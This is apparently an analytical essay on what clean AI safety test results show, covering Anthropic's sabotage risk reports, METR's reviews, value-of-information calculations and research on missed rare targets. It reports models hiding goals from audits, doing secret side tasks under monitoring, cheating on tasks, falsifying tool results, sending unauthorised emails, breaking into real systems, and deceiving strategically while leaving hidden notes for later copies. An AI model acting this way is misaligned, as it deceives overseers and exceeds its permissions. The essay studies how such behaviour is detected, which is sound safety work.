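2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason silently and carry out long plans makes it very difficult for it to do ambitious harm while the company's safeguards are in place.

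In terms of Bayes' rule, Anthropic's confidence in its training methods sets the odds before the test, "found no evidence" is the result, and the model's inability to hide its goals determines the test's sensitivity. Suppose the model had a 2 percent chance of having dangerous goals before the test. If a model with such goals could hide them 5 percent of the time, the clean assessment would lower that chance to 0.1 percent. If it could hide them half the time, the chance would fall only to 1 percent. Anthropic doesn't give numbers like these, but it accepts that none of the first three claims is enough by itself.

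Anthropic bases its estimate of the odds before the test mainly on experience. People had widely used the new model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, without seeing warning signs. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 rate the new model's training environments from 0 to 100 for how much they might encourage power-seeking, and no rating exceeded 18. Its researchers had also found it hard to deliberately create a misaligned model with a coherent, well-hidden goal.

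The evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals is more mixed. The model still made careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong or deleting files, and Anthropic reasons that a model this unreliable would have revealed any hidden goals at some point. When researchers told it to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main one, it succeeded 18 percent of the time with its reasoning monitored. Anthropic also tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it but users eventually would. This test is the most relevant to rare failures, but the researchers had not brought out the model's full ability and had no confidence in the results.

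Anthropic also cites its exercises with planted problems, which it says suggest that its methods catch at least the large majority of the behaviours studied. In one exercise, the automated audit identified the odd behaviour in seven of ten models instructed to behave strangely. That result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 39 percent, and the models were weaker than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then considers eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and rates the protections against each. The finding of no evidence matters most where monitoring is weak. For example, a model could deliberately do safety research slightly badly, by writing faulty code or pursuing unpromising ideas, without any single act looking suspicious. Anthropic rates monitoring as weak protection against this. The only protection it rates as moderate or strong is the model's lack of such a tendency, which it rates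 as strong. Anthropic relies less on the alignment assessment when considering whether the model could copy itself out of the company and operate alone, because that would require difficult steps that somebody would probably detect.

### What METR accepted and disputed

METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's case and asked the company more than two dozen questions about it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but in doing so it only accepted Anthropic's account of what the company had seen. METR's verdict was "Uncertain" on whether the model could have hidden such goals.

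METR expected models to recognise many of Anthropic's invented scenarios as artificial. It did not find the results very informative without a study of how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could manage, it found that Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different software and different checks for cheating. METR inferred that the assessment might have missed other behaviour too, some of it possibly worse.

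Because of these doubts, METR agreed less strongly on three of the eight routes to catastrophe, including deliberately poor safety research. These are the three routes for which Anthropic had rated the model's lack of a harmful tendency as strong protection.

METR also disputed a clean result that came from a staff survey. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the company's threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR thought it might also have put pressure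 on them. Because five of the 16 initially answered otherwise, the survey is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A more general criticism was that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. Anthropic had seen the model send unauthorised emails and falsify the results of failed tools, and explained this behaviour as eagerness to finish the job. That explanation may be right, but a developer that doesn't set a limit beforehand can explain each minor failure as it appears and never have to conclude that together they are a problem.

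METR was confident in its conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it can't justify the decision. It is also fairly weak evidence about hidden goals, because Anthropic was not monitoring customers' use of the model for sabotage and acknowledged that a cautious misaligned model might escape notice for many months.

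Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but the only redaction reworded one minor point. It had the same power over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues and made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information without being able to block a whole review.

### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk very low for the company's summer 2025 models. In April 2026, Anthropic again called the risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview but said it was higher than for previous models. In August, it raised the rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

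By then, the argument had grown from four claims to eight. In a claim-by-claim account, thezvi explains that those claims alone would still have led to "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is a sensible response to a surprise. Suppose a risk is one in 10,000 if the argument for safety is sound, and one in 100 if it isn't. With a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000. With a 20 percent chance, it is about 21 in 10,000, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

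The change doesn't prove that the February rating was wrong. That rating was for Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's August report mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Neither "low" nor "very low" has a number attached, and a few months without a catastrophe are compatible with both.

Anthropic also did not know in February that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter to the company complaining that the earliest incident, which Anthropic dated to April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found the January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine. So when Anthropic rated the risk from that model in February, its logs already contained unnoticed evidence of the break-in.

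That break-in would not have shown that the model had a hidden goal, and Anthropic had already allowed for the possibility that Opus 4.6 would sometimes misbehave in situations nobody had tested. The incident weakens the argument from experience more, because a lack of known warning signs is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed them. In the February case, Anthropic acknowledged part of this weakness, saying that it was not confident staff would report every important kind of problem and that it had not tested its automatic monitors end to end. Thezvi raises a similar objection to the August report, asking how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice a serious problem when it had overlooked the open internet connection in its hacking tests.

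"Very low" was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, given the evidence Anthropic had read, but Anthropic was too confident that it would have detected problems. This could be seen without hindsight, since METR had questioned the assessment's sensitivity in March, months before anyone found the break-ins.

A judgement that the risk is acceptable can also fail when the tests are sound. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and listed real-time filters among its protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report's disclosure that these filters had been off for some contractors for eleven months. Finding this required checking whether the filters were running, which more thorough testing of the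 model's answers would not have done.

### Can tests set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argued in December 2024 that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, at least with current methods, because testers may not have drawn out everything it can do. A model might also learn a missing skill from something it reads during a task.

They consider this problem worse for models acting on their own than for misuse. To rule out misuse, testers only have to find the dangerous abilities that human attackers could find, but a misaligned model might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out. They are equally doubtful about tests of tendencies. If a model misbehaves when testers give it a tempting chance, they learn that it is misaligned, but they learn much less if it declines, because it may have recognised the test.

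Kaur defends using clean results to support a different kind of claim, that failures are rarer than a given rate. A clean result on 520 prompts, for example, is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent but almost none against a rate of one in 10,000. A developer can calculate in advance, for any number of prompts, how common a failure must be for a clean result to count as good evidence against it.

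Kaur doesn't mention Barnett and Thiergart, and the two positions are more compatible than they seem. Kaur's limits apply to how often a model fails under one fixed procedure. Kaur concedes that a clean result, however many prompts it includes, is almost no evidence about whether a model could produce a harmful answer under *any* procedure. More trials make it less likely that testers missed a failure by bad luck, but they don't fix a weakness in the method that every trial shares.

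Testers can still gather evidence for an upper limit on a model's ability. If skilled testers with good tools can't get the model to do tasks much easier than the dangerous one, it probably can't do the dangerous one either. In March 2026, METR thought people could still build tests hard enough to put upper limits on what the models of the time could do.

Three months later, METR's own tests were not hard enough for Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on trends from earlier models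 and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

METR relied even more on other evidence for Mythos 5.1. It based that assessment primarily on past trends and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests only as a supplement (METR, 2026). Such an assessment may well be more accurate than one based on a few tasks, but it depends on the developer giving complete and honest answers.

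### What developers should publish

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, criticised companies for publishing test results that did not support their conclusions. METR made a similar criticism of another part of Anthropic's February work, on the risk that AI speeds up research dangerously. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

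A conclusion can be right even when the published argument for it is weak. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic revised its arguments in the Opus 4.6 case in response to METR's first review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of misalignment. A company can respond to criticism in this way only if it publishes premises that others can dispute.

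For results that consist of counts, Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries, which a developer would complete for each model and each kind of harm. The most important are:

- the kind of harm, and the way in which it might come about;
- the testing method, and whether one trial means a prompt or a whole red-teaming campaign;
- the exact number of trials and failures, counted in the same unit;
- the number of responses per prompt, and how strongly the results of related prompts are correlated;
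- the upper bound on the failure rate;
- how often the procedure flags a model known to have the problem, and how often it flags an acceptable one;
- how strong the evidence has to be, given the starting odds and the costs of a wrong decision;
- how closely the test prompts resemble real use;
- the strongest claim that the test supports.

If a developer suspects that a failure is too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it is relying on.

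Kaur's measurements show why the comparison with real use belongs on the list. Prompts in two popular sets of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real chatbot queries. This is unsurprising, because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. As Kaur acknowledges, the comparison doesn't show how closely the sets resemble real attackers' requests, because researchers have no large public collection of those.

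Kaur says developers already have all the data they need to fill in the template. This is plausible for the counts, which are enough to calculate a simple upper bound, but doubtful for the two detection rates, which require separate tests on positive controls and on acceptable models.

Kaur also reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm rate, and none included the information a reader would need to correct for related prompts. Kaur calls this review preliminary, and some later documents do better. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives both numbers for Apollo's test of falsified data.

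Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies could gain if developers had to do more testing. Readers can check the arithmetic themselves, but they should keep this interest in mind when considering how much Kaur wants developers to measure and report.

Even without the full template, a developer could describe its clean results more accurately. Kaur thinks that a developer who is worried about a very rare harm and finds no failures in 520 prompts should report an upper bound of one in 174 on the failure rate, instead of writing that it observed no harmful outputs.

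## What did the test change?

A developer can report a clean result accurately and still not know whether the test was worth running. That depends on the test's *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened with the test and what would have happened without it. The developer had to decide whether to run the test before anyone knew the result, so we should judge that decision by what the test could have changed. People tend to judge a test by what it found instead, because they can't observe what would have happened without it, and so a clean test looks like wasted effort.

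The value of information measures how much a test is expected to improve a decision. The statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reprinted 2000). We list the possible results, work out the best decision after each one, and compare the average outcome with that of the best decision made without the test. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard stressed that the value of information depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, as well as on probabilities. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment* applies the method to the Great Barrier Reef, where planners must choose between using a protective measure now and studying it first.

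Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that information from evaluating an AI agent is worth nothing to a company if it can't change a decision. If engineers can't repair anything, or have already set their repair schedule, evaluating the agent doesn't reduce its failures. The same is true if repairs are free and engineers have time for all of them, because they will repair everything anyway.

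A result can also leave a decision unchanged because of how the developer interprets it. Anthropic ran simulated influence campaigns using a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without refusal training, and reports that the model's score fell in the range associated with a higher level of risk. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears too easy for current models and the people they try to influence are simulated. Those objections are fair, but a developer could have raised at least the second before running the test. A low score would have been reassuring, so the test was useful only if a low score was a real possibility.

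### A test that gains 3.9 units

Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of a grave problem that would cost 1,000 units after release. The units could be millions of dollars or any other measure of harm. A test for the problem has a sensitivity of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and it costs 1 unit. Each alarm costs another 2 units because the developer delays the release while staff investigate. If the problem is real, they find and repair it.

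average gain = p × s × L − c − d × (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the chance of the problem, s the sensitivity, L the loss, c the cost of the test, d the cost of an alarm and f the false alarm rate.

Without the test, the expected loss is 1 percent of 1,000, or 10 units. The test catches the problem half the time, which saves 5 units on average. It raises an alarm 5.45 percent of the time, so alarms cost 0.11 units on average. After we subtract that and the cost of the test, the gain is about 3.9 units.

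The test finds nothing about 95 percent of the time, and each time the developer has spent 1 unit and gained nothing. All the benefit comes from the one release in 200 where the test catches a real problem. A developer that ran the test on 100 such models would have a 61 percent chance of catching no real problems, even though the average gain over the 100 would be about 389 units.

The example depends on staff learning from the alarm what to repair. If delay alone removed the problem, the developer should skip the test and delay every release. The loss would then be 2 units per release, whereas testing leaves an average loss of 6.1 once we count the faulty models that pass.

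### The inputs that decide the answer

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | In the example | Range tried | Gain across that range | No gain at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the problem | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | −0.6 to 23.9 | 0.22% |
| Loss after release | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | −0.6 to 48.9 | 222 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 10% to 90% | −0.1 to 7.9 | 11% |
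| Share of the loss that other safeguards would prevent | 0% | 0% to 95% | 3.9 to −0.9 | 78% |
| Cost of the test | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 4.4 to 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Cost of each alarm | 2 | 0.5 to 20 | 4.0 to 2.9 | 73 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% to 50% | 4.0 to 3.0 | never |

A developer can measure its own costs fairly easily, but within these ranges they don't change the answer. The answer depends on the chance of the problem, the harm it would do, the test's sensitivity and the strength of the other safeguards. A developer may know each of these only to within a factor of ten, and their effects multiply. If the chance, the harm and the sensitivity are all half as large as in the example, and other safeguards would prevent half of that harm, the benefit falls from 5 units to 0.3 and the test produces a net loss of 0.8 units.

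False alarms matter so little here only because an investigation takes few resources and always clears a sound model. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game showed that a long investigation can still end in the wrong verdict.

### What would monitoring have caught anyway?

Suppose the developer would begin with monitored use, and that this would prevent 80 percent of the loss without any test. The test is just as accurate, but monitored use would reveal most of what it finds, so the test now saves 1 unit instead of 5. It still costs 1.1, so it loses about 0.1 on average.

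Whether 80 percent is realistic depends on the failure. Monitored use let OpenAI pause its long-running model before the model reached anyone else, but other contestants had already seen its unauthorised contest entry. People often notice a failure only after it has happened, so monitoring is better at preventing later cases than the first. 80 percent may be about right for a model that occasionally deletes files it should have kept, but it is much too high for one that would steal its own weights once.

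A developer may not know how well its monitoring works. Suppose it thinks monitoring is equally likely to prevent none of the loss or 80 percent of it. Running the test gains 1.9 units on average. If the developer could first find out how good its monitoring was, it would skip the test half the time and save 0.1 units each time, so finding out is worth only about 0.05 units. If the test cost 3 units, finding out would be worth 0.95. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the value of finding out the expected value of partial perfect information, and describes it as a measure of how much a conclusion depends on one input. So doubts about monitoring are a good reason to study it before paying for an expensive test, but not to skip a cheap one.

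### Repairs made before the test

Developers may fix a problem because they know someone will look for it. The AI Security Institute sees this pressure as one purpose of independent tests. In the example, if expecting the test led the developer to halve the chance of the problem, the average gain would rise from 3.9 to 6.4 units, not counting the extra work. If the developer removed the problem altogether, the gain would be 8.9 units, and the test would never find a real problem.

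There is good evidence of deterrence elsewhere. In a Danish experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, people who received a letter threatening a tax audit reported more income. No comparable experiment on AI developers seems to exist, so anyone who credits a clean test with deterrence is mostly guessing. Deterrence works only for problems the developer expects the testers to find, and a developer could satisfy the testers by fixing only the behaviour in the test.

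### Lessons, delay and other work

A test can teach people something useful even if the release goes ahead as planned. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model that shows no dangerous abilities before its developer adds safeguards. Testing its refusals won't change the model's risk much, but it shows whether the same safeguards could work on a more dangerous model later.

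The time testing takes has to be weighed against this. The AI Security Institute says that its quick automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and that its most thorough tests can take several weeks. Delaying a release also delays its benefits. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) also count computing costs, access to sensitive parts of a model and disruption to the company's business. Several of them work for the European AI Office, which has to weigh these burdens because EU law forbids a regulator from demanding a test whose burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Mougan and colleagues conclude that there is no settled method yet for comparing the two.

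Mougan and colleagues measure the benefit of a test by how much it reveals about a risk. That is a sensible start for a regulator, but a test can reveal a lot without changing what anyone does. I would add the test's effect on decisions to their list of criteria. A regulator could ask the developer what it will do differently if the result is bad.

The biggest downside of a test may be the safety work that testers put off to run it. If a team could use the same week to repair a known weakness and save 5 units, running the test in the example instead would lose 1.1 units. Testing can also cause damage directly, as it did when Anthropic ran hacking exercises on machines mistakenly connected to the internet.

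### When a pass makes things worse

Suppose again that monitored use would prevent 80 percent of the loss, so that the expected loss without a test is 2 units. The developer runs the test, gets a clean result and decides it no longer needs monitoring. Half of the faulty models pass the test and, without monitoring, do their full damage. Including the costs of testing, the average loss is 6.1 units. The test has therefore increased the average loss by 4.1 units, minus whatever the developer saves on monitoring.

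This developer has misread the result. A pass lowers the chance of the problem only from 1 percent to 0.53 percent, and at that level monitoring still saves 4.2 units on average. Dropping monitoring makes sense only if it costs more than that. In the basic theory, free information can't hurt a single decision-maker who interprets it correctly and can ignore it. But in a company, staff can overrate a test, and the people who rely on a pass may not bear the risk.

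*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) proves that informative advice from AI systems can lead to worse final choices, because people who receive it do less checking themselves. The paper recommends that auditors record follow-up tests and reviews as well as final decisions. A developer could do the same after a clean safety test, to see whether its staff stop looking for problems.

### The year-2000 repairs

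Successful prevention is hard to tell from wasted effort, as people found after 1 January 2000. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent several years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars finding and rewriting them. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

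We would expect a quiet New Year in 2000 whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The better arguments used other evidence. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few problems, and argued that it would have been cheaper to repair many systems as they failed. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on computers and used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. They could also point to the faults that engineers had found, and to a few that nobody fixed in time. One of these made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from Down's syndrome screening.

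Quiggin's comparison is reasonable evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that all of it was, because a bank with millions of accounts can't easily wait for its systems to fail before fixing them.

The Y2K comparison fits a developer that repaired its model before or during testing and then had no incidents, because engineers in the 1990s also found faults and repaired them. People sometimes use it to defend AI tests that found nothing, but it fits those badly. If a test finds nothing and nobody changed anything in anticipation of it, a quiet year afterwards is no evidence that the test prevented a disaster.

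### What the 24-hour window changed

The 24-hour testing window for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as a coarse check on the most acute risks, could have changed what the company did with the model. If red teamers had got the model to steal its own weights, research leaders could have kept it out of the company's agentic tools, limited it to a small group or sent it back for training.

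The window's actual effects were more modest. Staff got the model about a day later than under the old routine, so it could do no damage in the agentic tools that day. The recommendation was to go ahead, as would have happened under the old routine. Anthropic later adjusted the model's training several times, with the incidents from internal use in mind. The company also learned how to run the next window better, which may be the main benefit of this one.

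This account lacks several inputs to a proper estimate: how likely the leaders thought a stop was, which findings would have caused one, how many hours the testing window took, and whether anyone fixed something beforehand because the window was coming. We also don't know what Anthropic would have done without the window. The clean result didn't widen anyone's access if Anthropic would otherwise have followed its old routine, but it may have led to some of the incidents if Anthropic would otherwise have let in a few teams at a time.

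Anthropic's view that the window was worthwhile is plausible even though the window missed the worst behaviour. As an example with invented figures, suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost $1 billion, the window cost $1 million including the delay, and it would have caught half of the models inclined to commit such a theft. If nothing else would have stopped those models, the window would pay for itself as long as more than one model in 500 had that inclination. A developer that trusted its other security would need a much higher rate to justify the window.

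### Tests that did bear on a release

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo did not think these attempts would have worked in practice, but the rate of deception was so high that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Axios reported the advice in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

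Anthropic released a later version of the model, but it is uncertain whether the advice stopped a bad release. Anthropic says that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen, and an early snapshot usually gets more training before release. The staff traced much of the problem to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business customer can give a model. They found that they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that included such prompts, though they don't think this was the sole cause. They needed several kinds of changes to training to correct the behaviour.

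In an appendix to its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) describes how early alignment tests influenced the training of Opus 4, an account developers rarely give. The results mainly affected how much training against harmful behaviour the model received, and how much weight that training gave to system prompts. Researchers also used the automated audit's tools to make a few dozen training tasks, but the tasks had no appreciable effect. The researchers made no meaningful use of the tests of sabotage ability during training.

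So tests did change the model, but we can't say how much of the change came from Apollo. We also don't know how the released model would have done on Apollo's tests, because Anthropic had no results from them for the final version. It relied on similar scenarios in its own audit and believed that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* said that not hiring Apollo again was a strange choice. The criticism is fair, because a second round would have shown whether the fix worked on the tests that had prompted the warning.

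The best-documented case of a test changing a release is Mythos Preview itself. Tests of its hacking ability showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work, although its safety policy did not require this. The decision was a clear departure from the company's usual practice, since it had never before published a system card for a model without making the model generally available. Within the same few weeks, another set of tests on the model found little and did not change the decision.

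Anthropic released its next model in two versions for similar reasons. According to Anthropic, the public version, Claude Fable 5, passes most hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and only vetted partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without those limits. With Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for hacking and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. A calculation that counts only the developer's delay would leave out this burden on users.

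Test results can also lead a developer to change a model without changing who gets it. SecureBio's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to supply a revised version, and Amazon retrained its unreleased model after the trial with radiological plans.

Testers need enough time for their results to change anything. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, and that OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days are enough to postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but probably not to retrain a model. Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that when the US government announced in 2026 that it would test leading models before release, it did not disclose what controls it might impose based on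 the results. Outsiders can't estimate the value of a test without knowing what a bad result would lead to.

### Records that would show the impact

A company that tests constantly can still lose track of what its tests achieved. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored a new batch of its interviews about every two weeks, while engineers changed the live version three times. Reviewers also rated versions still in development, and their average rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, but the worse version never interviewed any applicants.

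This looks like a success for the reviewers, but the engineers' change log never cites one of their findings. The engineers reversed one of the changes in late June, and Zhang and Esposito can't tell whether they did so because of the ratings or because of their own tests. The company also had no part of the service that it left unevaluated, so there was nothing to compare with. (The reviewers' detailed checklist barely registered the decline, which showed up only in their overall impressions. That is a useful lesson about the checklist.)

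To estimate a test's impact, a developer would need to write down some things before seeing the result:

- which decision the result will inform, who makes it and by when;
- what the developer would do if it ran no test;
- which results would lead to a different decision;
- how likely staff think each result is.

Afterwards it would add what changed, which finding led to the change, and whether anyone had already noticed the problem. It would also add how many hours and days the test took, what other work had to wait, and what happened once people used the model.

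The AI Security Institute already aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview included a section on "observations that could change our risk assessment", a month after METR criticised an earlier report for leaving this out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that someone write down the expected downsides of saying no or waiting, and that a project team note which claims it could remove from a safety case without changing the decision. If removing a test's result would leave the decision unchanged, the test had no direct effect on it.

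A simple way to see what a test changed would be for the people in charge to write down a provisional decision before they open the results and a final one afterwards. After a few dozen tests, the developer would know how often the two differed. It would still have to judge whether the new decisions were better, and some leaders would write whatever made the process look good. The comparison would also miss repairs that staff made because they knew a test was coming. To measure those, a developer could randomly choose which teams hear about an outside test in advance, then compare the number of faults that testers find in each group's work.

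## What should a run of clean tests do to the next testing budget?

A developer that has run the same test on 20 models and found nothing will eventually ask whether to keep paying for it. It can't decide from the results alone, because a test that misses nearly everything would also have passed all 20 models.

### Safe models or a blind test?

Suppose a share p of a developer's models has a certain problem, the test has sensitivity s, and staff investigate every alarm, so that false ones don't count. The test then finds a real problem in a share ps of models, and the chance of 20 clean results in a row is

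(1 − ps)^20

If 2 percent of the models have the problem and the test always catches it, ps is 0.02 and the chance of 20 clean tests is 67 percent. The chance is the same if 20 percent have the problem and the test catches one in ten, because ps is still 0.02. With the perfect test, none of the 20 models that passed has the problem, but with the weak test nearly four do on average, and the next model that passes has an 18 percent chance of having it.

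More clean results can't show whether problems are rare or the tests miss them, because even 1,000 would fit both explanations equally well. The results limit only the product of how common problems are (p) and the tests' sensitivity (s). Twenty clean results put ps below 14 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the sensitivity is 50 percent, p is then below 28 percent, but if it is 10 percent, p could have any value.

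The developer can tell these explanations apart by planting known problems. If the developer plants one in each of five models, the perfect test will catch all five, while the weak test has a 92 percent chance of catching at most one. This assumes the planted problems are about as hard to find as natural ones.

The developer should do this before it changes the budget, because the two explanations call for opposite decisions. In the previous section's example, a test with 50 percent sensitivity gained 3.9 units per model. At 5 percent sensitivity, it would lose 0.6 units. A developer that discovered this could save 0.6 units per model by dropping the test, but it would gain 4.5 units if it could switch to a test with 50 percent sensitivity at the same cost.

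Even if the planted problems confirm that the sensitivity is 50 percent, 20 clean results are a poor reason to stop testing. Suppose the example's starting estimate of a 1 percent chance of a problem rests on as much evidence as seeing 100 models, one of them faulty. Each clean result then adds only half a model to the 100, because the test misses half of the faults. After 20 clean results the estimate is one in 110, or 0.91 percent, and the test still gains 3.4 units. The developer would need about 700 clean models in a row before the test was no longer worth running, or about 70 if the original estimate rested on a tenth as much evidence.

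### When old results stop counting

That calculation treats the models as alike, but each new model can usually do more than the last. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives three reasons why this raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, it often solves problems in ways that are harder for users to follow, and people give it more access while watching it less closely. Testers can learn little about any of these changes from an older model's clean result.

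One way to allow for this is to discount old results. Suppose a developer runs 520 trials on every new model, never finds a failure, and gives each model's results half the weight of its successor's. The effective number of trials is 520 + 260 + 130 and so on, which never exceeds 1,040. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore starts at 0.57 percent and never falls below about 0.29 percent. The size of the discount is a judgement, but it should be large when a new model is much more capable, works for much longer or has new tools, and small when the developer has only adjusted the model's writing style.

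Old results count for more when the new model is no more capable than one the developer has already tested. Anthropic used this argument in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, which it considered no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The argument is reasonable, but any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new one. Six days after making the argument, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had broken into real systems.

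A weaker model still needs its own tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance Anthropic's frontier, but Anthropic rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

Anthropic's safety policy requires a new analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. The analysis must explain how the new model changes the report's conclusions. I would also require one when the company allows longer sessions or wider access, since either can make the same model more dangerous.

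### Rare problems and careless searchers

A long clean run can also make a test less sensitive, because people who rarely find anything get worse at looking. The psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with images somewhat like luggage X-rays. Their volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

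Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern when volunteers looked for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 10 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 31 percent when only 2 percent did. But volunteers who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 10 percent of the rare tools. Apparently, many volunteers without that option had noticed the tool just after answering "no".

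Experts make these mistakes too, even when they can take their time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening, seven were found by all six. Cancer was rarer in normal screening, but the radiologists also knew that the later session was a study. One might expect them, though, to take more care with patients they believed were real.

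Safety testers look for dozens of kinds of failure at once, and some kinds are much rarer than others. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a luggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

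Researchers have had trouble preventing people from missing rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, but simply slowing people down doesn't solve the problem. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done. It also caused more false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement can outlast the burst.

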